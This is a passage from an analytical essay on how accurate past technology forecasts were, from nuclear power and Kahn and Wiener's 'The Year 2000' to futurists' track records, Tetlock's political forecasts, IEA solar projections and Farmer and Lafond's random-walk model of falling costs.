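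But accountability includes a good deal of management as well as regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building around the reactor and traced about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 directly to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. In an earlier survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management: missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and crews in each other's way. The containment building makes up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, so the 30% may not apply to the rest of the plant.

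The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 added greatly to the costs and delays of plants under construction. Their median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and they took 2.2 times as long to build, according to figures that Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* takes from a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of that study's authors, argues that dramatic cost escalation was an American problem that followed the accident. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the study used selected data and, by relying on overnight costs, left out interest, which grows with every delay.

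The Three Mile Island accident helps explain why reactor orders did not recover, but it came too late to explain most of the forecasting error. The government had already cut its forecast for 2000 from at least 850 gigawatts to 340, about two thirds of the way to the real figure. Utilities placed their last order of the period in 1978, and they never finished any of the reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, the AEC had noticed rising costs by March 1968.

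### Why France built its reactors

France also overestimated electricity demand. Global Chance, a French group critical of the nuclear programme, cites an official 1973 forecast that the country would use 750 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000. Actual use that year was 430 billion. But the state-owned utility, EDF, cancelled none of its reactor orders, and France ended up with more capacity than it needed.

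Hansard's *European Community nuclear programmes*, from about 1979, records the European Commission's projections of nuclear capacity for 1990. The Commission projected 58 gigawatts for France, which had about 56, and 33.4 for Italy, which had none by the end of 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. The forecaster, the technology and the eleven-year period were the same for both countries. Once engineers knew how to build reactors, the accuracy of a forecast depended mainly on whether a government would keep paying for them.

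Costs also depended on national choices. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable. Liu and colleagues credit domestic suppliers, stable regulation and cheap state finance. The American increase was therefore not an inevitable result of physics or of safety rules in general, although dozens of separate American utilities would have struggled to copy China's advantages.

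World nuclear capacity was about 375 gigawatts around 2010, according to *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2011), and was still close to that in 2025. In December 2025, Aris reported in *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall* that China was building 26 reactors and the United States none. The American government now aims to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, which would still leave it at less than half of the AEC's lower forecast for 2000.

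## The Year 2000 and other forecasts scored at their due date

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, forecast that the European Economic Community would have 370,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000. Kahn worked on nuclear war strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, another research centre, in 1961. The book brought together five years of the institute's work on the future, and a biographer of Kahn called it the most important single work in its field. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely to arrive in the last third of the century. Because they published the whole list in advance with one deadline, scoring it gives a success rate.

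### A hundred innovations

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge each of the 100 items independently. Muehlhauser (2016) describes their five-point scale in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 one that might still come true, 4 one that was wrong, and 5 one that made the judge wonder what the authors had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 items met that standard.

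| The four best-rated items | The four worst-rated items |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining, power and other purposes |
| Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
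| Many uses for lasers and masers (their microwave counterpart), such as measuring, cutting and communicating | Human hibernation for hours or days |

The best-rated items all extended something engineers could already do in 1967. Communication satellites were in orbit, lasers were seven years old, and American organisations had tens of thousands of computers. Nobody had put a healthy person into hibernation, so the two hibernation items had no existing trend to extend.

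The item about nuclear explosives is harder to judge than its rating suggests. Read literally, the prediction came true, since the Soviet Union had made a reservoir with one in 1965 and had set off more than a hundred for civilian purposes by 1988. The judges presumably took it to mean that engineers would use such explosives routinely, which never happened.

Albright's threshold can also give odd results because the scale combines two questions, whether a prediction came true and how impressive it was. If seven judges score an item 2 and the eighth scores it 3, the average is 2.125 and the item fails, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four judges score it 1 and four score it 3, the average is exactly 2 and the item passes, although half the panel thought it hadn't happened yet. Muehlhauser doubts that a better calculation would change the overall result much, and a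 second count supports him. The futurist Andy Hines graded the same 100 items alone, trying to be strict, and found that 49 had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 had come close.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields, and about 80% of those in computing and communication were right. None of the other eight fields did better than about 50%. They included health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment, according to Bell Labs' summary of the study. Albright attributes the difference to the steady rate at which computing hardware was already improving and getting cheaper in 1967. Moore and Ware had relied on the same trend.

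### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, usually long before. They added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates.

The simplest interpretation is that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. If so, they were hugely overconfident, and Muehlhauser compares them unfavourably with untrained people, who are typically right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of the answer to a moderately hard general knowledge question.

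Muehlhauser also considers a milder interpretation, in which the forecasters agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had a great likelihood, meaning a probability between about 65% and 90%. They would then have expected at least 59 innovations to arrive (65% of 90) and perhaps 86 or more (90% of 95). The actual number was still lower, but by much less.

He prefers the harsher interpretation because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 17% (five to one against) and 83% (five to one in favour). If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the 100 innovations on the first list must have had a probability above 83%.

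That argument has weaknesses. A probability just above 83% would mean about 83 successes, not 90 to 95. The argument also assumes that Kahn and Wiener thought every innovation on the first list was likelier than any of the 25 on the second, yet they said they disagreed with 5 to 10% of the estimates on the first list. They must therefore have thought some of those innovations less likely than the rest, and perhaps no likelier than the most likely of the 25. Muehlhauser himself finds it hard to imagine that they expected nearly all of such a radical and specific list to come true. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser found hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions.

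Kahn and Wiener were overconfident by Albright's count under either interpretation. Their confidence was justified only if the milder interpretation is right and all of Hines's near misses count as correct, which brings the total to 74. That is generous, since they expected most of the innovations to arrive long before 2000.

Muehlhauser points out that no one asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for judging how hard the list was. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were also so vague that the judges could hardly agree on them.

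### Scoring by date

Albright's panel asked only whether an innovation had arrived by the end of the century. A company deciding when to replace its machines also needs to know when the innovation will arrive, because one that arrives twenty years early can ruin the company as surely as one that never arrives.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, but those for 11 years or more only 14% of the time.

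Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were best at predicting when events would happen. The researchers could not explain why forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a later study by the same group of analysts, found a much higher success rate with the same rule. It took forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, and about 35% of the 435 that could be checked succeeded. The study covered population and economics as well as inventions, but this doesn't explain the difference, since 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded.

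The choice of documents probably explains much of it. Two NASA reports contributed 65 forecasts, of which 34 succeeded. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, only 13 of the 63 technology forecasts in the other documents (21%) succeeded. NASA also had an advantage over Kahn and Wiener because some of its forecasts were about systems it planned to build itself. One was about how much data its relay satellites would carry by 2000.

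Mullins also scored 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and 12 of them (37.5%) succeeded, a rate close to Albright's result for the list of innovations. With a horizon of 33 years, the window ran from about 1990 to 2010, so a forecast could come true ten years late and still count as a success.

Gordon and Helmer's RAND study did much worse, with only about one in six of its forecasts succeeding. Wording was part of the problem. One item predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the panel meant.

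Three of Mullins's conclusions need qualification:

- **Accuracy did not fall as the horizon lengthened.** The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the window widens with the horizon. A ten-year forecast had to fall within a span of six years, and a 30-year forecast within a span of 18, so equal rates of success don't mean that the long forecasts were equally precise.
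- **Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.** One can measure an error in years only if the event happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 187 described something that had not happened. Whenever such a forecast predicted an invention by a certain date, the forecaster was either too early or entirely wrong, and the average leaves those cases out.
- **Every method beat random guessing.** Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. Expert elicitation succeeded 17% of the time in the trimmed sample. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and Mullins treated a failure to show this as proof that the method was better.

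Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find the figure for random guessing convincing either. To calculate it, Mullins had to assume a range of years for a guesser to choose from, and the figure depends on that range.

Trend extrapolation succeeded 48% of the time and expert elicitation 16%, before Mullins removed the most extreme errors. Trend extrapolation may well be the better method, but we can't conclude that from these figures, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study. The comparison is therefore mostly between that study and three other documents on different subjects. Even among those three, the success rate varied from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for one of the NASA reports.

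### Scoring by availability

The most favourable results come from military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) chose five publications from 1990 to 2000 that described land warfare in about 2020, and extracted 81 statements from them. The sources included a magazine article, a think tank's report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Typical statements were that tanks would fire laser-guided shells and that unmanned ground vehicles would serve as scouts.

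Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements, with at least four of them judging each one. A statement counted as true if anyone in the world had tested a complete working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial scores, such as 0.5 for a system with only half the predicted abilities. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than averaging the scores, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

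The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. This difference is probably not due to chance, and it resembles the one Albright found between computing and other fields. Statements about sensing scored highest, averaging 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets averaged 0.50.

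Several of Kott and Perconti's decisions helped the forecasters. They left out statements that were too vague to judge. They also removed qualifications, so that "this may be possible if research goes well" became a plain claim that the technology would exist. That made some forecasts bolder than the forecasters intended, but it also gave guarded forecasts full credit when they came true. The five sources sometimes contradicted one another, which also helped. One predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one, so the collection would get some credit unless ground vehicles had the gun and aircraft didn't.

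The judges scored the statements roughly two years before 2020, which worked against the forecasters because any predicted system that appeared in those two years could count as a failure.

Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to promising directions for research. This is a much weaker test. Researchers can work on a promising idea for decades without producing a usable machine, so hardly any plausible forecast would fail it.

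### Why 14% and 76% can both be right

Fye and colleagues checked whether an event had happened close to its predicted date, while Kott and Perconti checked whether a working system existed by a given year, however long it had existed. Suppose that in 1995 someone forecast an unmanned scout vehicle for 2020. Fye and colleagues' window would extend 30% of the 25-year horizon, or seven and a half years, on either side of 2020, from mid-2012 to mid-2027.

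| First working vehicle | Must arrive within the window | Must be available by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Wrong | Right |
| 2018 | Right | Right |
| 2024 | Right | Wrong |
| 2035 | Wrong | Wrong |

Neither rule is stricter in every case, but an availability rule never penalises a forecaster for predicting too late a date, and a single working system is enough to satisfy it. Many forecasts of the kind that Fye and colleagues scored are about how widely customers will have adopted a technology, which can take decades longer than building the first working system. Partial credit raises the military figure further.

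The scoring rules can't explain the whole difference, since Mullins found 35% with the same window that had given 14%. The forecasts also differed in subject and difficulty. Nobody has scored a single large collection under both rules, so we can't say how much of the gap each cause explains. An army could reasonably use the higher figure to decide which research to fund, since that depends on what will become possible, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide when to retire a tank.

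Kott and Perconti compare their result with a smaller study that has a clearer baseline. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years and that nine others would not. When Parente and Anderson-Parente checked in 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin for each item would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about once in 21 attempts. That is decent evidence of skill, though 18 items from one field are too few to show much about long-range forecasting in general.

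### Scores for individual futurists

Many well-known futurists claim better records than any of these. Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67% when they checked their own forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 86%, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct.

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions that supporters had cited for the 86% accuracy figure, and found that 7% were accurate. The gap can be this large partly because many predictions have several parts. If a prediction has five independent parts and each has an 80% chance of being right, all five will be right about a third of the time. A strict judge will mark about two thirds of such predictions wrong, while a lenient judge may mark nearly all of them right.

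However, some of Kurzweil's predictions were wrong no matter who scores them. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. At that rate, a person's remaining life expectancy would never run out. Luu found that the real increase in 2001 was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The worldwide figure was high because poorer countries were catching up, which is weak evidence of how long people in the healthiest countries can live. Growth in life expectancy had been roughly steady or slowing since 1950, so simply extrapolating the trend would have given a much less dramatic and more accurate forecast.

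Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people whose records were already known to be good or bad. Everyone on it whose predictions were old and clear enough to score did poorly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, scored 10%, although Luu thought Dixon's general picture of the future was much better than that.

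For contrast, Luu added some people remembered for good predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but mostly by betting against other people's unlikely predictions, so his score can't fairly be compared with the others. Luu concluded that the better forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything. That is plausible, but Luu chose the good forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well, and other people with as much knowledge may have failed and been forgotten.

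Karnofsky (2022) reached a milder verdict, stated in his title, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to know whether past futurists' mistakes are a good reason to ignore forecasts of transformative AI. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "big three" of science fiction. The consultancy Arb Research then collected and scored predictions from their non-fiction. Karnofsky didn't choose the three directly for their accuracy, but as one reader objected, science fiction may be more likely to become a classic if the future it depicts doesn't look ridiculous later, so they may have been better forecasters than most.

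Readers also disputed individual scores. In 1964 Asimov predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, which is right on any interpretation. Heinlein's predictions were harder to score. He wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and people reached orbit twelve years later. Arb marked this wrong because the line comes in a passage about old people retiring to the Moon, which suggests he meant travel for ordinary passengers. Heinlein also predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked this correct, but after a reader pointed out that nothing like it exists, Arb's data collector agreed to reclassify it as ambiguous. The reader still thought it was wrong.

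### Political forecasts over 25 years

The problems with wording mostly disappear when researchers set the questions in advance and ask for probabilities, as Tetlock did in his study of political experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which fell due in 2022. One set was about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, after at least one verifiable test, and another was about changes to national borders. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

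A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well the forecasters told the cases apart. The score is the chance that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons as likelier to do so than a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Giving every country the same probability also gives 0.5, so a forecaster can't do well by predicting no change everywhere.

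| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation lost almost no accuracy over 25 years, and their lead over well-informed generalists grew. Specialists in border disputes had no such lead. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists can check for them, whereas borders change for many local reasons that have little in common.

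The score measures only the ranking of countries, but the average probabilities allow a rough check of calibration. In the 25-year forecasts, the specialists' averages for all 23 countries add up to about 3.8 new nuclear powers, and three emerged (India, Pakistan and North Korea). On average, specialists gave each of these three a 71 to 75% chance, while generalists gave 51 to 54%. The specialists' largest error was Iran, which they gave a 52% chance.

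Forecasters can also go wrong when they stretch a short-range probability over a longer period. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and what happens in one period doesn't affect the next, its probability of happening at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century. Adding up the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. A risk of 10% in each five-year period compounds to 41% over 25 years, but a forecaster who thinks of a country only as "a bit risky" may give almost the same answer for five years as for 25.

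These results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but they rest on very little evidence. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, and one of them, India, had already exploded a nuclear device by 1988. Tetlock and colleagues admit that their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude and the forecasters had to hurry. They add that the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if Iran had built a bomb and its neighbours had followed. The bomb was also more than forty years old in 1988, so the specialists had to judge who would build a known device, which is much easier than judging what one that has not been invented yet will be able to do.

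### Omissions

None of these scores falls when a forecaster leaves out something important. Six of the 1937 committee's thirteen inventions, or 46%, became about as important as it could have hoped, which is almost exactly the rate Albright found for Kahn and Wiener. The committee missed radar, penicillin and the jet engine, but those omissions don't lower its score.

Forecasters can raise their scores by leaving out doubtful predictions. Suppose one forecaster lists ten inventions that are almost certain, and all ten arrive. Another lists the same ten and fifty doubtful ones, of which twenty arrive. The first scores 100% and the second only 50%, but the second list included three times as many of the inventions that arrived.

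Tetlock's method partly avoids this, because forecasters score worse if they gave a low probability to a country building a nuclear bomb and it later built one. But the method covers only the surprises that somebody thought to ask about in 1988 or 1997.

Kott and Perconti didn't count the important technologies that the forecasts missed, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. They argue that overlooking a weapon is as serious as predicting one that never appears, because an enemy may build the overlooked weapon. To count omissions, someone would have to list the most important technologies of 2020 without looking at the forecasts, then check how many the forecasts had mentioned. Townes did this informally for the committee's 1937 forecasts and found nine technologies they had missed.

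## Solar power: expert estimates against extrapolated costs

Mullins could not determine whether expert judgement or trend extrapolation gave better forecasts, because the two kinds of forecast mostly covered different subjects. Solar power allows a fairer comparison. Since about 2000, agencies, economic modellers and panels of specialists have estimated how much solar capacity the world would install or what it would cost, and anyone could have extrapolated the same quantities from published figures.

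A solar module is a panel of photovoltaic cells, which turn sunlight directly into electricity, and is priced per watt of output in full sunlight. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) traces the price from $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, to 82 cents in 2013, a 2,330-fold fall after adjusting for inflation. Over roughly the same period, nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, while coal still cost about what it had in 1890.

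### How much solar the world would install

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes long-range projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In 2000, according to Energy Bulletin, it expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020. The world had about forty times as much. In early 2016, with many more years of data, the agency expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity a year, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024), but the world added about 75 that year and 100 the next.

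*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra of the agency's successive projections for annual solar installations. Each projection starts from the latest figure and then runs flat. The next year's projection starts higher, because installations have grown, and runs flat again. So the agency's experts were doing little more than assuming that annual installations would stay at their current level.

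Commercial analysts also underestimated solar, as PV Tech points out in *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The table also lists two of their forecasts, with approximate outcomes.

| Forecaster | Forecast (gigawatts) | Outcome (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2000 | 18 in total by 2020 | over 700 |
| IEA, early 2016 | 50 added each year | 75 in 2016, 100 in 2017 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124 to 157 added in 2021 | 175 |
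| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | no more than 120 to 125 added in any year to 2024 | over 450 in 2024 |

The IEA forecast total energy demand better than it forecast solar power. A study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found the demand projections largely accurate. Demand usually changes by only a few per cent a year, so cautious forecasts of it tend to have small errors, whereas solar capacity was doubling every two or three years.

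Extrapolating installations would also have given the agency a forecast that was far too low. Manufacturers had shipped roughly 0.3 gigawatts of solar cells in total by 1990 and 1.4 by 2000. Two more decades of growth at that rate would have brought the total to about 30 gigawatts in 2020, which is well above the agency's figure but less than a twentieth of what the world had. Growth sped up after 2000, largely because Germany and then China subsidised solar power, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier shipments alone.

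Extrapolation later failed in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an ambitious IEA scenario in which photovoltaics would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and only 2 or 3% of its energy, so the extrapolation was far too high, and the IEA scenario will probably turn out too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they gave no error range for the 20% figure.

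By the end of 2024 the world had roughly 2,000 gigawatts of solar capacity. According to the IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, solar will make up about 80% of the growth in renewable capacity over the next five years.

### Whether a scenario is a forecast

The agency usually answers its critics by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. Each one describes what would happen if governments adopted a certain set of policies, and the New Policies Scenario in Hoekstra's graph was based on policies that governments had already adopted or announced. If China then supported more solar power than it had announced, the scenario's assumption no longer held, and we can learn nothing about the agency's judgment from it.

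This is a reasonable answer for any single year, but it is less convincing for a long run of errors in the same direction, since the agency could have learned that governments kept doing more than they had announced. It also doesn't explain errors in cost projections that assumed strong policies. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) selected the IEA and academic projections that assumed the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technical progress. Even these consistently overestimated the cost of solar electricity.

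The agency also publishes short-range figures that it does call forecasts. In May 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% from the one it had made only six months earlier, as Evans reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021).

A minister who has to approve a power station needs to know how likely a scenario is, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* reports that in 2024 the agency began to explore "sensitivities" around its main outlook, such as faster or slower sales of electric cars. These show what the outlook depends on, but not how likely each outcome is.

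### What solar power would cost

The academic projections came from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and inform the United Nations' climate panel. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and every one was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, an annual fall of 2.6% compounds to a total fall of 23%, 6% to 46%, and 15% to 80%.

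Many of these models already included a rule that made solar power cheaper as the world built more of it. Without limits, this rule can create a runaway loop in which lower costs lead to more construction, which lowers costs further. Modellers therefore capped the rate of construction and set a minimum cost for solar power. Way and colleagues found no evidence for these minimums, and actual costs had already fallen below several of them.

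Social pressure may have had a similar effect on individual experts. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, though costs did fall that much in that time.

### Experts and models on the same technologies

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a comparison that was not possible with Mullins's data. They found six energy technologies that had both earlier expert estimates of the 2019 cost and an observed cost for that year. They then ran four statistical models using only the data available at various earlier dates. Some models extrapolated the fall in cost over time, and others tied it to how much capacity the world had installed. The longest forecast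 horizon was ten years.

The expert and model forecasts each covered a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about one outcome in ten should fall outside a well-calibrated range. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the models' central estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

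But the models were also too pessimistic. Their central forecasts were higher than the real cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because the whole energy sector changed structurally as governments adopted supportive policies and markets responded.

Six technologies are a small sample. If a method's forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five out of six would be too high about one time in nine. The six technologies were also not independent, since the same policies affected all of them over the same decade. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

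Other evidence also suggests that experts' ranges are too narrow. In 2015, wind power specialists surveyed by Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, thought there was only a 10% chance that costs would fall below their low estimate. Costs fell below it within five years. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find the experts seriously overconfident. Meng and colleagues also collected 2030 forecasts for ten technologies and found that the experts' ranges were generally still narrower than the models'.

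Experts are sometimes too optimistic about costs. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The costs of both solar and nuclear power changed more than forecasters expected.

### Cost as a random walk

An extrapolated line is of limited use unless we know roughly how far the outcome may stray from it. Moore's 1965 line had no error range. Farmer and Lafond set out to calculate an error range that would apply to any technology whose cost falls by a roughly steady percentage.

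Let p be the cost of a technology in a given year, after inflation, and let y be the natural logarithm of p. They use logarithms because equal percentage changes in the cost then become equal steps in y. Their basic model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here t is the year and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in y. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The last term, n(t), is that year's shock, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The larger σ is, the more the yearly change in cost varies around the drift.

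This is called a random walk with drift. A shock is permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the price by 20% this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. In the more familiar method of fitting a straight line through all the past data, by contrast, a cost above the line tends to return to it.

To forecast, one estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and continues it from the latest cost for τ years, where τ is the horizon. The estimated drift is simply the total change in y over those m years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last costs. The forecast can then be wrong for two reasons:

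- **New shocks.** Each future year adds an independent shock with variance σ². After τ years their combined variance is σ²τ.
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** An average of m yearly changes has a variance of σ²/m. The forecaster repeats the same error in every one of the τ years, so it multiplies by τ, and its variance by τ². This contributes σ²τ²/m.

Together they give the formula

variance of the forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m).

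At short horizons, new shocks matter more than uncertainty about the drift. The two matter equally when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that the uncertainty about the drift matters more.

### Ten and twenty years of solar prices

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the log price of solar modules, ending in 2013, when the price was 82 cents a watt. The changes had a mean (μ) of −0.10 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.15.

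The central forecast for ten years ahead is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or 30 cents. The bracket in the formula is 10 + 100/33 = 13.0, and multiplying it by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.293 and so a standard deviation of 0.54. About 95% of outcomes should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the central forecast. That is 1.06 in logarithms, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the price by 2.9, so the range is 10 to 87 cents.

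For twenty years, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−2), or 11 cents. The term in brackets is 20 + 400/33 = 32.1, which gives a variance of 0.723 and a standard deviation of 0.85. The price could therefore range from 2 to 59 cents, a factor of 5.3 on either side of the central forecast. Doubling the horizon multiplies the variance by about 2.5.

The same method can compare two technologies. Suppose solar power costs three times as much as a rival whose price has no trend. The central forecasts cross after 11 years, when e^(−0.10τ) = 1/3, and solar then has an even chance of being cheaper.

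### Testing the formula on old data

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical costs. They started with records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible past year, they estimated each technology's drift using the previous five yearly changes, then forecast its cost for every later year up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Because many of these overlapped, they generated thousands of artificial data sets with the same structure to judge how much the results could vary by chance.

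The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the shocks are not independent, and that an unusually good or bad year tends to lead to another. They added a parameter θ, the fraction of one year's shock that carries over into the next. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon.

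| Solar module price, 2013 dollars | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | $0.30 | $0.11 |
| 95% range, independent shocks | $0.10 to $0.87 | $0.02 to $0.59 |
| 95% range, θ = 0.63 | $0.07 to $1.26 | $0.01 to $1.07 |

The top of the corrected twenty-year range is nearly a hundred times the bottom. Even after 33 years of fairly steady progress, a sound twenty-year forecast had to include a small chance that solar modules would cost more than they did in 2013.

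The close match between predicted and observed errors is partly a result of fitting. When Farmer and Lafond measured θ in the individual records, it averaged only about 0.25. They chose 0.63 because it reproduced the observed errors, so that value may also reflect other problems, such as drifts that change over time.

The choice of technologies is a bigger concern. Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, and they judged this from each technology's whole record, which no forecaster could have done at the time. Suppose a cost falls for ten years and then rises for ten. A forecaster halfway through would have extrapolated the fall and been badly wrong, but the test would probably have excluded that technology. The results may therefore make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Many of the records were also for industrial chemicals and ended in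 the early 1970s.

Solar prices since 2013 provide a test of the forecast. In 2024 Chinese manufacturers sold standard modules for around 10 cents a watt, which is 7 or 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The central forecast for that year was 27 cents, and the 95% range with θ = 0.63 ran from 6 cents to $1.24. The price was inside the range, but the formula gave only about a 5% chance of a price that low or lower. If the formula had assumed independent shocks, the price would have been just outside the range. Buyers in countries with tariffs paid a good deal more than the Chinese price, so a world average would be closer to the central forecast. Large new solar plants produced electricity for about 4 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2024.

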